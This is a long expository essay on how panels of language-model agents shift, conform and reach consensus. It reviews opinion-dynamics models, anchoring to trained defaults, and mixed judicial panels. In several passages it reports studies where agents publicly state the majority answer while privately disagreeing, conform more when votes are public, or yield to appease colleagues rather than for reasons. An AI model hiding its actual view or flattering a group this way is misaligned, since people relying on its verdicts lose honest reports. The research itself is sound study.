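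In Chen and colleagues' financial crisis scenario, ordinary agents shifted about as much with one extreme agent (2.79 points) as with ten (2.76). The differences were small even after the first round, although ten extremists should move a network much faster than one if agents average each other's views. A single extremist could be enough to cause the shift, but the agents might also have become alarmed just from discussing failing banks, in which case the number of extremists would make little difference. The study can't rule this out because it compared the final ratings with ratings from before any interaction, not with ratings from a discussion that had no extreme agents.

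Their experiment with a repeated game does include that comparison. Pairs of agents chose whether to cooperate, and the extreme agents never did. With GPT-5.5 agents, the overall cooperation rate was 95% without extremists and 83% with them. The five extremists' own refusals would have lowered the rate only to about 91%, so the ordinary agents must have cooperated less too. But refusing to cooperate protects a player from someone who never does, so this result doesn't show that a stubborn member would persuade a panel to change its verdict.

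On questions with right answers, one stubborn member often has little effect. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had a model make a decision after reading advice from five others, some of which were instructed to argue for a wrong answer. They used older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 12B. Most withstood one or two misleading advisers, but their accuracy collapsed once three of the five were misleading. A lone misleading adviser did more damage when it wrote more. The deciding model responded only once, so Ko and colleagues did not test whether a single adviser could change its answer over several rounds.

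The best example of an unyielding member on a small panel judging values is GPT-4.1 in its simultaneous debates with Gemini. Although it wasn't told to hold its position, it changed position in only six of 1,000 debates and prevailed in nearly every disagreement that the two resolved. Such a member can determine the outcome if the panel must keep talking until it agrees, whereas under majority voting, as on an appeals court, two colleagues can outvote it.

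### Yielding without a social cost

A judge who dissents has extra writing to do and may strain relations with colleagues. An AI panel member has neither problem, because it writes an explanation whichever side it takes and doesn't have to work with the other members afterward. If these were the only reasons an unpersuaded member would join a majority, AI members would join only when persuaded.

Telling a model that its vote will be public can nevertheless change how it votes. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a meeting room. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several others preferred the other. Two versions of the prompt differed only in one sentence, which stated either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see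 each member's name and vote.

Four of the six models followed the others more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to a public vote alone, but it conformed more when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review or that the same team would continue working together. Llama 3.1 8B did not conform in any condition. The other members knew no more about the fruit when the vote was public than when it was secret, so new information cannot explain the difference.

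This is the closest AI equivalent to a judge who goes along with colleagues to keep the peace. The models may have learned from human writing how people behave when others are watching, and reproduced that behavior when the prompt described such a situation. But the choice of fruit was trivial, and Bito and colleagues assigned each preference, so a model had little reason to insist on the one it was given. The experiment does not test whether a public ballot would sway a model on a question as divisive as abortion.

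Designers can remove the social setting from an AI panel by keeping votes secret and leaving names, reviews and future meetings out of the prompt, but much of the yielding would probably remain. Shu's judges saw the others' verdicts without names and in random order, and still moved almost entirely toward the majority.

### First votes, consensus rules and instructions

Private first votes keep a record of disagreement that discussion would erase. Before discussion, the majority on Shu's panels was wrong about 24 pieces of code, and at least one judge had dissented in 16 of those cases. After three rounds of discussion, the panels were wrong about 22, all unanimously, so the final votes alone gave no warning of these errors.

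A first vote also makes each member more likely to stick with its answer. Batra and colleagues labeled another member's message as the model's own previous answer, without changing the wording. This multiplied the odds of the model choosing that message's answer by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Private first votes thus protect members from copying the first speaker, but they favor whichever member is least likely to change its answer. In the Reddit debates, they moved the advantage from Claude to GPT-4.1.

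The rule for ending a discussion also matters. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) distinguishes three levels of required agreement: more than 50% of the members, more than 66%, and all of them. On a panel of three, two members satisfy either of the first two levels, so a lone dissenter can block a decision only if it must be unanimous. On a jury of twelve, the levels require seven, eight and twelve members.

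In tests of legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that panels of larger models generally performed better when they had to agree, while panels of small models did better by voting. The small models often adopted the first or most common line of reasoning even when it was wrong. If a panel of such models has to be unanimous, it is likely to agree quickly without examining the minority's view closely.

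Instructions can make panel members more or less willing to change their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tried one prompt that made agreement as important as the correct verdict and another that told each model to prioritize convincing its opponent. The table shows the share of simultaneous debates that ended without agreement.

| | Original prompt | Agreement equally important | Convince the opponent |
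|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |

Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that stressing agreement did not raise the rate of consensus, but their figures show that it did for both pairs that included GPT-4.1. All three models changed their verdicts more often under that prompt, and GPT-4.1's rate rose most. Claude and Gemini were already flexible, and making both more so may have led them to swap verdicts, or move past each other's, instead of agreeing. GPT-4.1 was still much less likely to change its verdict than either of its partners, so the prompt reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

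## The pull of what the underlying model already believes

Instructions can make an AI panel member quicker or slower to change its verdict, but the direction of the change may depend more on its training. When a conservative persona shifts toward a liberal one, the liberal persona may have persuaded it, or the model playing both roles may be drifting back to the answer it would give with no role.

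### Partisan personas on a single model

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024) had a model write 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas and play them in debates about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent, told only that it was an American, showed which way the model leaned by default. During the debates, each agent rated how serious the problem was on a scale from 0 to 10. The main model was GPT-3.5, now several generations old, but two small open models behaved similarly.

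The default agent hardly changed its ratings. On gun violence, racism and climate change, it leaned toward the Democrat, and the Republican moved a long way toward both of them. On illegal immigration, it leaned toward neither side, and both partisans moved toward the middle. The partisans therefore compromised only where the model had no clear leaning.

When Taubenfeld and colleagues left out the default agent, the partisans still drifted the same way, so that agent's arguments can't explain the drift. Two Republicans debating each other also became more moderate, so the Democrat's arguments can't fully explain it either. In the mixed debates that Bandaru and colleagues ran with other models, the Republican again usually yielded.

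Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model but kept the same personas. They put 100 political questions to a Republican persona, collected 20 answers to each, and trained the open model Mistral 7B on those answers in under ten minutes. When they reran the debates, all the agents, including the Democrats, rated climate change as less serious than before and illegal immigration as more serious. Because the personas were the same, the retraining must have caused the difference.

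### Why averaging keeps a panel within its starting range

The simplest mathematical account of discussion is a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In each round, every member adopts a weighted average of the current opinions:

new opinion = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the members' opinions, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose two members start at 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each gives its own opinion a weight of 0.8 and its colleague's 0.2. They move to 4.4 and 5.6, then to 4.64 and 5.36, and get ever closer to 5.

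Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness in 1990. In their model, each member also keeps returning to where it began:

new opinion = λ × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − λ) × (own starting opinion)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how open the member is to influence. With λ at 0.7 and the same weights as before, the two members settle at about 4.5 and 5.5 and never fully agree.

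Both models only average opinions, so no one can move outside the range of starting opinions. This means the two members of a pair can't both move in the same direction, as the two Republicans did.

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) assumes that the Friedkin-Johnsen model describes AI discussions well. If so, the group's result is a weighted average of the members' initial beliefs, with weights that depend on the question. On this view, discussion determines whose first answer counts most, but can't produce a position more extreme than any member's first answer.

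### Adding an anchor

In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) add a second influence, a fixed position that keeps attracting the member whatever its colleagues think. For a panel of two, their rule is

new opinion = own opinion + α × (colleague's opinion − own opinion) + β × (anchor − own opinion)

The consensus gain α sets how strongly a member is pulled toward the colleague, and the anchor gain β sets how strongly it is pulled toward the anchor. Setting β to 0 gives DeGroot's model. Placing each anchor at the member's starting opinion gives a version of Friedkin and Johnsen's model.

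Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.3, and two members who start at 4 and 6 share an anchor at 8. In the first round, the lower member moves up 0.4 toward the other member and 1.2 toward the anchor, reaching 5.6.

| Round | Member A | Member B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Both members end at 8, outside their starting range, although the panel began evenly balanced around the neutral point of 5. They come within a quarter of a point of each other long before they stop moving. If the panel stopped then, its verdict would be about 6.5, but if it kept talking, it would end near 8.

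Now suppose that one member has an anchor at 2 and the other at 8. They settle near 3.7 and 6.3, where the two pulls on each member cancel out. The final gap is the distance between the anchors multiplied by β / (β + 2α), or 6 × 0.3/0.7, which is about 2.6. If the members started at their anchors, both have become more moderate without agreeing. (Their average was 5 throughout, so the moderation is in the members' positions and not in the group's average.)

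| Starting positions | Anchors | Final positions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | Both at 8 | 8 and 8 |
| 2 and 8 | Both at 8 | 8 and 8 |
| 2 and 8 | Both at 5 | 5 and 5 |
| 2 and 8 | 2 and 8 | 3.7 and 6.3 |
| 4 and 6 | 2 and 8 | 3.7 and 6.3 |

The members' starting positions do not affect where they finish. The second row resembles the debates on climate change, in which the Republican persona moved toward the Democratic one, and the third resembles the debate on illegal immigration. In the last row, discussion pushes the members slightly further apart, because they started closer together than the balance between their anchors allows.

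### Evidence for anchors

Pokharel and Dantu tested their model on medical diagnosis. Three copies of an AI model read a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for the most likely diseases, then revised them over five rounds, each reading one other copy's answer and short explanation. In one discussion, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any copy's initial estimate.

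They fitted the anchor model to two runs of each case and used it to predict the changes between rounds in a third. The table gives the fit as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than using the average change, and negative for worse ones.

| | Runs that left the starting range by more than 0.10 | Anchor model, runs used for fitting | Anchor model, unseen runs | Better averaging model, unseen runs |
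|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.61 | −0.94 | 0.13 |

The anchor model fitted all three language models well on the runs used to fit it, but it would have done so even if anchors did not exist, because it has more adjustable parameters than the averaging models. On runs not used for fitting, it clearly beat averaging only for Llama. The estimated pull of the anchors was about equally strong in all three language models, but only Llama's anchors lay far outside the range of its starting answers. They were not closer to the truth, since Llama's groups ended on the correct disease in 43% of runs and the other two models' groups in 57%.

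Even the result for Llama has another possible explanation. The unseen run always used the same case as the two runs the anchor was fitted to. If the copies tend to raise the same new arguments whenever they discuss a particular set of symptoms, their answers will shift in the same direction each time, and the anchor will predict the third run.

The task was medical diagnosis, so applying the anchor model to questions of value is an inference. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*. They simulated networks of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control, using language models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Software scored each post from −1 (against) to +1 (for). The researchers compared eight mathematical models of how the opinions changed, some with a pull toward one position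 shared by all the agents.

That shared pull mattered most. Including it cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%, and it helped in eight of the nine combinations of model and topic. Including pulls toward an agent's own starting opinion or toward like-minded agents improved the predictions little. In the fitted equation for Llama on gun control, the shared position is 0.85 and other agents have almost no influence. Agents starting at opposite ends of the scale, −1 and +1, would end near 0.64 and 0.87, so their disagreement would nearly disappear with hardly any persuasion.

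Probine and colleagues warn that the shared position they observed may reflect the prompts and the scoring software as well as the model's training. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated some of these influences. They had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements, on topics from the shape of the earth to whether pizza is better than sushi, and asked for opinions on each statement and its negation. Agreeing with both indicates a tendency to agree rather than an opinion on the topic. Llama 3.1 8B showed this tendency strongly, while GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast showed almost none.

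Even with that habit accounted for, the pull toward the model's default opinion was the best single predictor of change in all six models. The default was close to the scientific consensus where one existed and nearer to neutral on matters of taste. In GPT-4o mini and Grok, the two most capable models tested, the other agent's influence was at least as strong as the default's. Those two also changed their opinions least, so their partners' influence was large only relative to a weak pull from the default.

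Other research supports plain averaging. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that discussions were largely consistent with the Friedkin-Johnsen model for most language models, but not for Mistral Large. Pokharel and Dantu suggest that both findings can be right. When a member starts from the answer its training favors, its anchor and starting opinion are the same, so the anchor model makes the same predictions as Friedkin and Johnsen's. Persona instructions can start a member far from that answer, and then the two models' predictions can differ.

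### Newer models and committed personas

None of these experiments included a control in which personas answered repeatedly without discussion. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) includes such a control, using mostly recent models. In each group, ten copies of one model answered a survey about subsidies for electric vehicles over 20 rounds. Half had personas strongly in favor, such as a climate scientist, and half strongly against, such as the head of a taxpayers' union. The table shows how many ended on their assigned side and how far they moved on average, on a scale from −1 to +1.

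| | On assigned side, no discussion | On assigned side, discussion | Movement, no discussion | Movement, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 97% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 60% | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Personas can therefore last longer than the earlier experiments suggested. GPT-4.1, which rarely changed its verdict in the Reddit debates, had two camps that stayed apart whether or not they talked. Claude Opus 5 gave up its assigned positions most readily, but about half of its movement occurred only with discussion. The pull of the model's existing beliefs can't by itself explain that half, because it acts with or without discussion. Simple averaging could, because the average of a group split evenly between two camps is near the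 middle.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues got a different result when they tested ten weaker personas, whose views ranged evenly from one side to the other with an initial spread of 0.47. The spread among Claude Opus 5 agents fell to 0.14 without discussion and 0.16 with it, so they converged about as much either way. The spread among GPT-4.1 agents rose to 0.60 without discussion but fell to 0.34 with it, which suggests that they influenced one another.

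Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues fitted mathematical models to the discussions among these weaker personas. A model with a pull toward one shared position fitted best only for Gemini 3.7 Flash, in four of five runs. The estimated position was −0.29, mildly against subsidies. The Friedkin-Johnsen model fitted best for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A designer therefore can't assume that a new AI model has a strong anchor on a given question, or that it lacks one.

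### One model for every view, or a different model for each

If a shared model pulls personas together, personas running on different models should stay further apart. *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) tested this in 480 debates about whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. One agent had no assigned position, and the other was told to argue for human causes, for natural causes, or neutrally. Each agent ran on either GPT-6 Luna or the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and rated its own opinion from 0 to 6.

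| Unassigned agent | Assigned agent | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 1.47 | 0.21 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 1.85 | 1.60 |
| Luna | Gemini | 2.20 | 3.03 |
| Gemini | Luna | 1.63 | 2.33 |

Two copies of Luna nearly agreed by the end, while pairs of different models moved apart. The small change between two copies of Gemini could be chance. When Luna played the assigned role, it moved about 1.2 points toward human causes whichever model it debated. Its partner's arguments therefore seem to have mattered less than its own leaning toward human causes. Luna averaged 5.91 out of 6 for human causes when it had no assigned position.

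The widening gaps fit the case in which members start at 4 and 6 but have anchors at 2 and 8. The gaps widened even though the debates sounded agreeable, with agents across the whole experiment accepting about nine in ten of each other's arguments. But a model's first answer does not always predict where it will drift. Without an assigned position, Gemini started at 4.72, on the side of human causes, then moved toward natural causes even when debating another copy of itself.

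*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) examined two policy questions on which people's values differ, rather than a scientific question like the cause of climate change. One was how to balance keeping families together with protecting children, and the other was how to make housing affordable. Seven evaluators read a debate among advocates of three options, then independently ranked the options. Each had instructions to judge by a particular value, such as safety, efficiency or simplicity. In 25 runs per question, every evaluator used Mistral 7B. In 35 other runs, each evaluator used a different model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

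Sela measured agreement on a first choice with an index that is 0% for an even split and 100% for a unanimous vote. Using different models reduced the index from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. The leading option's share of the seven evaluators' votes fell from about 5.6 to 4.5 on child welfare and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing.

On housing, the winning option also changed. When one model played every role, public housing won 23 of 25 runs. With seven models, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing won 12 and deregulation won 3, with 5 ties. On child welfare, the option that offered families the most support won nearly every time under both arrangements.

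The evaluators never saw one another's rankings, so the personas were alike because of the model they shared, not because they influenced one another. Voting without discussion prevents judgments from drifting between rounds, but it can't create differences that were missing from the first votes.

Some of the extra disagreement may not reflect the assigned values. Three of the seven evaluators had the same instruction to prioritize safety, yet they behaved quite differently when they ran on different models. Sela matched each model to a value whose vocabulary it already tended to use, so the design can't separate the benefit of using several models from the benefit of a good match. When Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether the evaluators' reasoning followed from their values, only about half of the expected conflicts between values involved sound reasoning on both sides. The only single-model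 panel used for comparison ran on Mistral 7B, and another model might have produced a more varied panel by itself.

Sela's evaluators worked alone because, in earlier versions of the system, many of them switched to whichever option nobody had criticized after reading one another's criticisms. In ten runs where they reread only their own reasoning, none changed its vote.

### Values set by prompt and values set by training

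In the anchor model, a prompt sets a member's starting view and training sets its anchor. The difference matters more the longer a panel talks. Suppose a member with an anchor at 8 sits on a panel of three, each member is pulled toward the other two, and the gains are the same as before. The other two hold views at 2, either because a prompt tells them to or because training put their anchors there.

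| The member's colleagues | Its final position, opponents set by prompt | Its final position, opponents set by training |
|---|---|---|
| Two allies | 8 | 8 |
| One ally, one opponent | 8 | 6.7 |
| Two opponents | 8 | 5.3 |

Opponents with trained values have a lasting moderating effect, and two such opponents moderate more than one. Opponents whose values come only from a prompt moderate for a few rounds, then drift to 8 themselves, so the panel looks mixed at first but ends up unified. This is only a calculation, and the results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash show that some models hold a prompted position much longer than it implies.

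Training experiments support the distinction. Brockers and colleagues trained five versions of the open model Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, each on messages expressing a different level of agreement that the issue is important. They then told agents running on each version, and on the other models they compared, including the original Mixtral, to disagree strongly. Only the version trained to disagree had an estimated anchor on the disagreeing side.

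Choosing models from different companies is an easier way to vary the training, but many of those models lean the same way on political questions, so their default views may be similar. Training copies of one model on opposing material gives a designer more control but makes the copies somewhat less capable. As Taubenfeld and colleagues trained Mistral 7B more heavily on Republican answers, its default rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 out of 10 to 1.9, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 59% to 49%. Another method, which taught the model to prefer Republican answers to Democratic ones, lowered the rating further, to 0.4, but lowered the test score only to 57%.

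## Whether a more moderate verdict is a better one

Panels whose members have differing values sometimes give more moderate verdicts than panels whose members share values. Whether those verdicts are better depends on the standard. If a question has a right answer, such as whether a driver ran a red light, the better verdict is the more accurate one. If people disagree about values and no answer is right for all of them, the verdict can be judged by how fairly the panel represents them. Verdicts should also be consistent, so that parties with similar cases get the same result whichever panel hears them. A verdict can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a panel that rejected every claim would treat similar cases the same way but would often be wrong.

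### When the middle is wrong

Suppose a driver owes a claimant $100,000 if the light was red and nothing if it was green. The evidence makes red 70% likely.

| Award | Error if the light was red | Error if the light was green | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| $70,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 | $42,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

One side has the facts right, so an award halfway between the two sides is certain to be wrong. It also has the largest average error of the three. Its one advantage is that it is never off by more than $50,000, which might matter to someone who mainly wants to avoid very large errors.

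A middle verdict does better when panel members err in opposite directions. If two appraisers value a wrecked car at $8,000 and $12,000 and it was worth $10,500, they miss by $2,500 and $1,500, while their midpoint misses by only $500. Splitting the difference never misses by more than picking a member at random would on average, but it can still be far less accurate than following the member who is right.

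The most accurate verdict can be more extreme than any member's initial verdict, for example when several members reach the same answer from independent evidence.

### Different models, different errors

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas tested whether discussion makes small AI models more accurate. Each group consisted of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models answered alone, then exchanged very short messages until they agreed or reached ten rounds. They used 14 photographs to estimate how many plastic disks were in a jar. They also rated 100 papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS, which had chosen half for oral presentation and rejected the rest. Finally, they forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup before each round was played.

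On all three tasks, the answer a group agreed on was modestly more accurate than the average of its three initial answers. In the jar task, the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5, so the groups' counts were still far off. For the World Cup, the groups' average forecast beat the average of the individual forecasts in 31 of the 44 events. The groups' average forecast was statistically indistinguishable from the prices on Polymarket, a betting market, even though the models had no information about the teams' recent form. Forty-four events are too few to rule out a small difference.

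Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion in the jar and peer review tasks, the only two where the researchers tried them. But the best single model (Gemini for the jars and the football, Claude for the papers) was more accurate than the mixed groups on all three tasks. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best, so a mixed group is a reasonable choice when the best model is unknown. A designer with plenty of past cases and known answers could test the models and use the most accurate one.

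These gains came from using different models, which is not the same as using models with different values. Political values have no bearing on how many disks are in a jar, but the models differed in what they knew and in the mistakes they tended to make, so one could correct another. Two copies of one model could have opposed political personas and still miscount in the same way. Conversely, Sela found that evaluators assigned the same value disagreed when they ran on different models. These results support using several models, but they don't show that adding a conservative to a liberal panel makes it more accurate.

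Discussion does not always help, even when the models differ. *DeliberationBench: When Do More Voices Hurt?* (2026, unrelated to the study of the same name about deliberative polls) tested weaker models on questions with right answers. When the models disagreed most, and so seemed to have the most to learn from one another, a simple baseline scored 71.3% and one discussion method scored 15.1%.

### Representing people who disagree

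A compromise is also only one of several defensible ways to represent people with different values fairly. Suppose 60 of 100 residents think a certain injury deserves $10,000 and the other 40 think it deserves $60,000. The average, $30,000, is a compromise that gives every resident's opinion equal weight, but none of them chose it. A majority vote gives $10,000, which doesn't reflect the views of the other 40. A panel could also report the split and leave the decision to someone accountable to the residents.

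A panel can represent people only if it keeps their reasons during discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (June 2026) measured how many reasons panels keep. The study used 710 personal disputes from Reddit and 1,044 contested news stories. GPT-5 broke each into short facts and marked as critical those whose omission could change how someone judges the issue. Four agents each received some of the facts and an assigned answer, yes or no. They wrote opening statements that included nearly all their facts, then read one another's statements and rewrote their own three times.

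The table shows the share of critical facts that no agent still mentioned after the third round, when every agent could read all the others.

| | Reddit disputes | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 21.7% | 28.3% |

When each GPT-4.1 agent could read only some of the others, the loss reached 72%. The agents' positions grew more alike over the same rounds. Their statements also kept general claims better than specific details.

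Rewriting alone explains only part of the loss. GPT-4.1 agents that rewrote their statements about the news stories without reading anyone else's lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in discussion. But in each round of discussion, agents received their own and others' last statements, not their original facts, so a fact missing from every statement could not return. A panel whose members can all reread the case file should lose fewer facts. *The Deliberative Illusion* suggests a shared record of the evidence.

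A mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents kept 59.8% of the critical facts in the news stories, while a group of three generations of GPT kept 35.7%. Most of this advantage probably came from including two models that lose fewer facts. Groups running on just one of the mixed group's models kept 32%, 65% and 72%, an average of 56%, so the mixed group did only slightly better than its members' average. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but did little to preserve the facts.

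AI groups can also make people seem more united than they are. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle. Participants saw four cards and had to decide which to turn over to check a rule such as "a card with a vowel has an even number on the back". Shao created one agent for each participant and gave it that person's first answer. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons at length before answering.

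Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% ended unanimous, compared with 85.2% of the matching AI groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao also replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that the models could not rely on a familiar solution. In that version, 98.7% of the reasoning groups were still unanimous, but 74.0% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

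Results from a logic puzzle are weak evidence about moral disagreement, and Shao found the opposite pattern when agents replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents converged less than the students had. Five groups are too few to establish a rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that AI panels always exaggerate agreement.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested how well AI agents represented a South Korean citizens' panel that had debated whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built the agents from the panel's survey records. At the start, 57% of the citizens favored resuming construction, while the share among the agents ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model. None of the six models reproduced the panel's final opinion, and agents that discussed the question gave much the same results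 as agents that worked alone. Errors in a simulated panel can therefore come from the agents themselves, before any discussion.

### The case for mixed panels

Sunstein and colleagues defend mixed courts against the objection that people who already know which rulings they want would do better with more judges from their own side. They think this objection goes too far. When the law favors one answer, a judge from the other side is more likely to notice if like-minded colleagues depart from it, as the whistleblower account holds. In other cases, nobody knows in advance which party's appointees are right, and a mixed panel hears more of the reasonable arguments.

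They also count moderation itself as an advantage under uncertainty, since many people who are unsure choose a position between the extremes. This part of their argument is weaker, because in the red-light case the panel is uncertain and the middle award is still the worst of the three on average. Hearing both sides is useful because it helps a panel find the better answer, which may not lie between the two sides.

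Congress already limits how many members of one party can sit on some bodies that decide cases. On the Securities and Exchange Commission, the limit is three of the five members. Courts have no such limit, partly because of the belief that judges apply the law and do not make policy. Sunstein and colleagues reply that their voting data show judges making policy too, at least where the law is unclear.

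They limit the argument to what they call "reasonable diversity". A scientific panel gains nothing from a member who believes the earth is flat, nor does a court from a judge who refuses to obey the Constitution. They also concede that a mix would not help if only one party's appointees had legal wisdom. On this view, mixed courts are desirable when each side has something to contribute and nobody can say beforehand which side is right.

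Equal treatment is a separate argument for mixed panels. Sunstein and colleagues consider it a serious problem for the rule of law that a litigant's chances depend on which judges are randomly assigned. If every panel had to be mixed, the rate of liberal rulings in their 2004 sample would range from 39% to 50%, instead of from 34% to 61%. In a large circuit split evenly between the parties, the overall rate would stay at about 45%, so neither side would gain from the rule. Tiller and Cross (1999), in *A modest proposal for improving American justice*, suggested limiting random assignment because it sometimes produces panels with only one political orientation.

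Mixing models reduces the role of chance in a verdict only if the outcome does not then depend on something equally arbitrary. In the Reddit debates, the order in which the models spoke influenced whose verdict prevailed. Two people with identical disputes could get different results from the same mixed panel if the software changed the order.

One-party panels can also be defended because they produce a wider range of legal positions, which gives the Supreme Court more to choose from when it settles a question. Sunstein and colleagues accept that this has some value, but reply that the Court reviews so few cases that the appeals court nearly always has the last word.

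### Compromise without reasons

Posner (2007) objects in *Does Political Bias in the Judiciary Matter?* that reform proposals, including mandatory mixed panels, wrongly assume that judicial bias is always harmful. If a panel's bias favors the right answer, moderating it makes the verdict worse. Supporters of mixed panels can reply that nobody can reliably identify those cases in advance. That reply works only if panel members with opposing views change a verdict more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

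A panel that exchanges reasons might meet that condition, but one that only bargains might not. In Fischman's model, a majority that cares little about a case gives way to avoid a dissent. One could defend this because it gives weight to how strongly people feel, which a simple vote ignores. That defense is harder to make for AI models, because GPT-4.1's persistence in simultaneous debates does not mean that any group of people cares more about the outcome.

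*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that conflicts of value should stay visible and that users should be able to tell whether an AI system changed its position for a reason or to appease someone. A panel's explanations are a poor guide to this, because models often settle on a new answer before writing the reasoning for it. A better test is to vary the quality of the arguments each member receives. If a member changes its verdict as often for bad arguments as for good ones, its agreement adds little support to the result.

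### Hidden disagreement

A panel may also look more united than it is because some members state the majority's answer but give a different one when asked privately. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a mathematical model of when this prevents a group from correcting a mistake. It uses three rates:

- c is how often a member whose private answer differs from the majority's states the majority's answer anyway.
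- a is how often a member who does this also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- γ is how strongly open disagreement moves members toward the right answer, after subtracting moves away from it.

Suppose nearly everyone is wrong and only a few members have the right answer. In each round, the number of members who are privately right is multiplied by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows if this is above 1, which happens when c, the share of disagreements that members hide, is below γ / (γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the threshold is about 55%. When members hide 30% of their disagreements, the minority grows by 27% per round. When they hide 70%, it shrinks by 17% per round and the group stays wrong.

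Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine AI models by giving each agent part of the evidence and asking it for both a public and a private answer. Groups further above their thresholds generally gained less from discussion, although the pattern was unclear on one of the four sets of questions. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hidden disagreement and increased the gain, while telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effects.

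Models that reason before answering hid less disagreement, but they privately adopted the majority's answer so often that they stayed above the threshold. They also tended to share only the evidence that supported their own answers. More capable panel members would therefore not necessarily solve the problem.

All these groups were copies of one model answering questions with right answers, so the thresholds may not apply to mixed panels judging values. A private answer is what the model writes when told that nobody will see it, which may not be what it "believes". Either way, software can collect private verdicts before and after discussion and publish them beside the panel's decision. *KITA AI* (2026), a system for debating public policy, goes further and reports a failure to agree as a result in its own right.

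Reporting a panel's split suits advice better than adjudication. A minister choosing a housing policy can use a report that the panel split four to three and why, but a court has to decide who wins. Even in court, the losing side and any later reviewer can see from a recorded split that the case was close.

### Who chooses the mix

Someone has to decide which values a mixed panel should include and in what proportions. If 70% of the public holds one view, a panel with one member from each side gives the other 30% more influence than a proportional panel would. Sunstein and colleagues' limit to reasonable views does not settle how to choose the panel, because people also disagree about which views are reasonable.

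Party labels make the choice easier for courts, but they leave some people out. Take Care's *The constitutionality of the 5 5 5 Supreme Court plan* defends a proposal to balance the Supreme Court between the two main parties, but concedes that reserving seats for their members might violate the rights of independents and supporters of smaller parties. It suggests having the Senate's majority and minority leaders draw up lists of candidates, who would not have to belong to either party. Independents could then hold these seats, but they would have no say in who fills them because both leaders come from the main parties.

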